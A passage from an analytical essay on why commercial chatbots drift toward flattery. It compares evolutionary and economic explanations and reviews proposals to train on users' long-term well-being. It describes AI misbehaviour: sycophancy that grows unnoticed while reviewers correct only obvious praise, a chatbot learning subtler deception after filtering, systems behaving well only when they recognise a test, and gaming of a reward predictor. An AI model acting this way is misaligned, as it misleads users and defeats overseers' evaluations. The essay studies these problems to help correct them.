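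Selection still operates when companies copy each other, just as bacteria often exchange genes and still evolve. Copying lets a behavior spread across the market even if the company that started it never grows. Good policing could spread this way too. But rivals can see a charming personality on the day it launches, whereas they can see a launch review only if the company publishes it. Engaging behavior therefore probably spreads faster than the checks on it.

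Another objection is that no major AI developer appears to have failed because of sycophancy. Character.AI did go bankrupt, but its computing costs exceeded its revenue. However, selection between companies does not require any to fail, only that some grow faster than others. A more serious weakness is that nobody has shown that sycophancy slows growth.

For some companies, such as those that sell advertising or companionship, engagement also makes the business grow. Both parts of the Price equation may then be positive, as Hendrycks would expect, and the levels no longer conflict. The multilevel account can describe this situation but can't be used to predict which companies will be in it, because that depends on their customers, their costs and the law.

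Boudry and Friederich are more hopeful about markets, because aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies competed. They credit regulation, liability and consumers' preference for safety, though they acknowledge that AI has more uses than either technology and that engineers understand it less well. Flattery is also harder for markets to correct than plane crashes, because everyone can see a crash and investigators can trace it to an airline, whereas many people enjoy flattery and never learn that it harmed them.

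### An explanation without biology

A simpler explanation is that a company knows flattery earns money now and may damage its reputation later, and chooses the amount that leaves it best off. Suppose each extra percentage point of flattering replies earns $20 million. If the public finds out, s extra points cost the company $10 million times s squared, since extreme flattery causes far more outrage than mild flattery. The company puts the chance of discovery at q, expects the loss to come after t years, and values money a year away at 90 percent of money today. In millions of dollars, it expects to gain

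20s − 0.9ᵗ × q × 10s²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the company's best choice, s = 1/(0.9ᵗ × q). If discovery has a 20 percent chance and the loss comes after three years, the company chooses 6.9 extra points of flattery. If the loss came immediately, it would choose 5. If the loss still came after three years but the chance of discovery were 40 percent, it would choose 3.4. In this example, doubling the chance of discovery reduces flattery more than removing the delay does.

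This account explains most of the decisions in the table. OpenAI reversed the April update once the damage to its reputation was obvious, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for teenage users when the legal and political risks had grown. The account does not require treating a handful of companies as a population, and it is the better explanation for deliberate decisions like these.

On the multilevel account, flattery can rise a little with each model update, without anyone deciding that it should, as long as nobody measures it. The formula above has no term for the number of updates, so it predicts that flattery will stay the same if revenue, risk and managers' expectations do. A company could test the two accounts by comparing two products with similar customers and legal risks but different update schedules.

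The accounts also differ on what happens when a chatbot gets a new owner. If managers choose the level of flattery, a new owner with different customers should soon choose a different level. If the behavior comes from the weights and training data, it should persist until somebody looks for it and trains it out. If the sale of Character.AI goes through, researchers could test this by repeating the audit of its goodbyes under the new owner.

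A third difference is that the formula describes one company and ignores its rivals. In the multilevel account, customers' dislike of flattery changes the market more when companies differ more, because people who leave one company can then find a better one.

Existing evidence does not decide between the economic and multilevel accounts. Conlon and Schwardmann found roughly level sycophancy in models since 2024, which fits both. The April update fits the economic account less well, because OpenAI recognized the extra flattery only after launch. An economist could answer that companies make mistakes and that monitoring every behavior is expensive. But if unmonitored behaviors can build up from one update to the next, the economic account now includes the main idea of the multilevel one.

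### Flattery that escapes notice

On either account, a company mainly removes the flattery it expects someone to notice. Suppose a chatbot gives gushing praise in 10 percent of its replies and quietly agrees with a mistake in another 10 percent. User ratings multiply the odds of each by 1.1 at every update. Reviewers' corrections also multiply the odds of gushing praise by 0.8 each time, but the reviewers have no test for quiet agreement. After ten updates, praise has fallen to 3 percent of replies and quiet agreement has risen to 22 percent. The reviewers see a large improvement, although the two kinds of flattery together have risen from 20 to 25 percent of replies.

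Hendrycks makes a related argument about deception. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during official emissions tests, so regulators rewarded its cars for passing the test rather than for being clean. An AI system might similarly learn to recognize a test and behave well only then. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, which makes the argument nearly circular. They add that in a truly Darwinian version, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

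Subtle flattery gives such a reason without any intention to deceive. The reviewers in the example respond at every update, but only to praise, and their apparent success makes them less likely to look for anything else.

Two experiments support parts of this argument. After Williams and colleagues filtered out obvious deception, their travel-booking chatbot learned a subtler kind. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined quarrels, agreement raised people's intention to return more when it came without a friendly tone. But nobody appears to have shown subtle flattery replacing obvious flattery across successive versions of a commercial chatbot.

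### Feedback after weeks instead of seconds

A company could find more of this flattery by asking users about a conversation weeks later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that developers offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a person who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. A rater who saw only one exchange would reward the comforting answer "They're probably just busy." Repeated over several weeks, that answer can keep the person from looking honestly at the situation, although no single reply was wrong. The paper also cites families who described weeks of growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, but rarely a single catastrophic reply. Tests that cover only one session will miss harm that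 builds up this way.

Training on later outcomes is difficult because a survey after a month may show that the person regrets what happened, but not which of 200 replies contributed. This difficulty, known as the credit-assignment problem, encourages developers to use immediate ratings. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of signal that differ in cost.

- The cheapest is to score single replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a person tolerate uncertainty or see another point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict good outcomes.
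- A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards.
- The most expensive is to collect outcomes over time and train the chatbot on comparisons of whole conversations, favoring those that led to less regret or more clarity.

The prediction method can use potential-based shaping. Suppose the predicted chance that the user will later be glad of the conversation rises from 40 to 55 percent after one reply, then falls to 50 percent after the next. The first reply earns 15 points and the second loses 5. The total always equals the last prediction minus the first, so the chatbot gains nothing by lowering the prediction and raising it again. Anderson and colleagues note that shaping helps with credit assignment but that people still have to define a good outcome. A chatbot might also learn to produce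 conversations that the second model wrongly predicts will go well.

The delay is a smaller obstacle. The company may have replaced the chatbot by the time the answers come in, but it can still use those answers to improve the predictive model and apply that model to new versions immediately.

A/B tests could use later outcomes without solving the credit-assignment problem, because they compare whole versions of a chatbot. To detect a difference of 0.01 standard deviations in later regret, a company would need roughly 80,000 answers per version. If 5% of invited users answered, it would have to invite 1.6 million people per version, which is feasible for a product with more than 900 million weekly users. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and a severely delusional user might report great progress.

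Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-up surveys are noisy and could encourage surveillance. They want the surveys to be voluntary and collect as little data as possible, and they point out that engagement measures already shape people's lives without comparable scrutiny. To avoid paternalism, they would let users choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator, or a coach that challenges them. The chatbot would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

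Making the coach optional protects people's freedom but limits its benefit. Those who most enjoy agreement are probably the least likely to choose a coach, and anyone who doesn't choose one would still talk to a chatbot trained for approval. Anderson and colleagues also argue that design features are not enough on their own, because they would keep conflicting with a model that has learned to please. They ask developers to disclose what each mode optimizes for and to repeat the same tests after major updates, which could reveal a slow rise in agreement.

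Later feedback would catch harm that users eventually discover. The office worker whose chatbot approved the wrong tax formula would know of the mistake within three weeks. A person who followed flattering advice and lost a friend may never connect the two, and could report a month later that the chatbot had been right. Anderson and colleagues therefore want separate constraints for harm to other people, which mostly doesn't show up in individual users' satisfaction. To enforce them, developers would need information from outside the conversation, or tests that give a chatbot both sides of the same quarrel and check whether it agrees with each.
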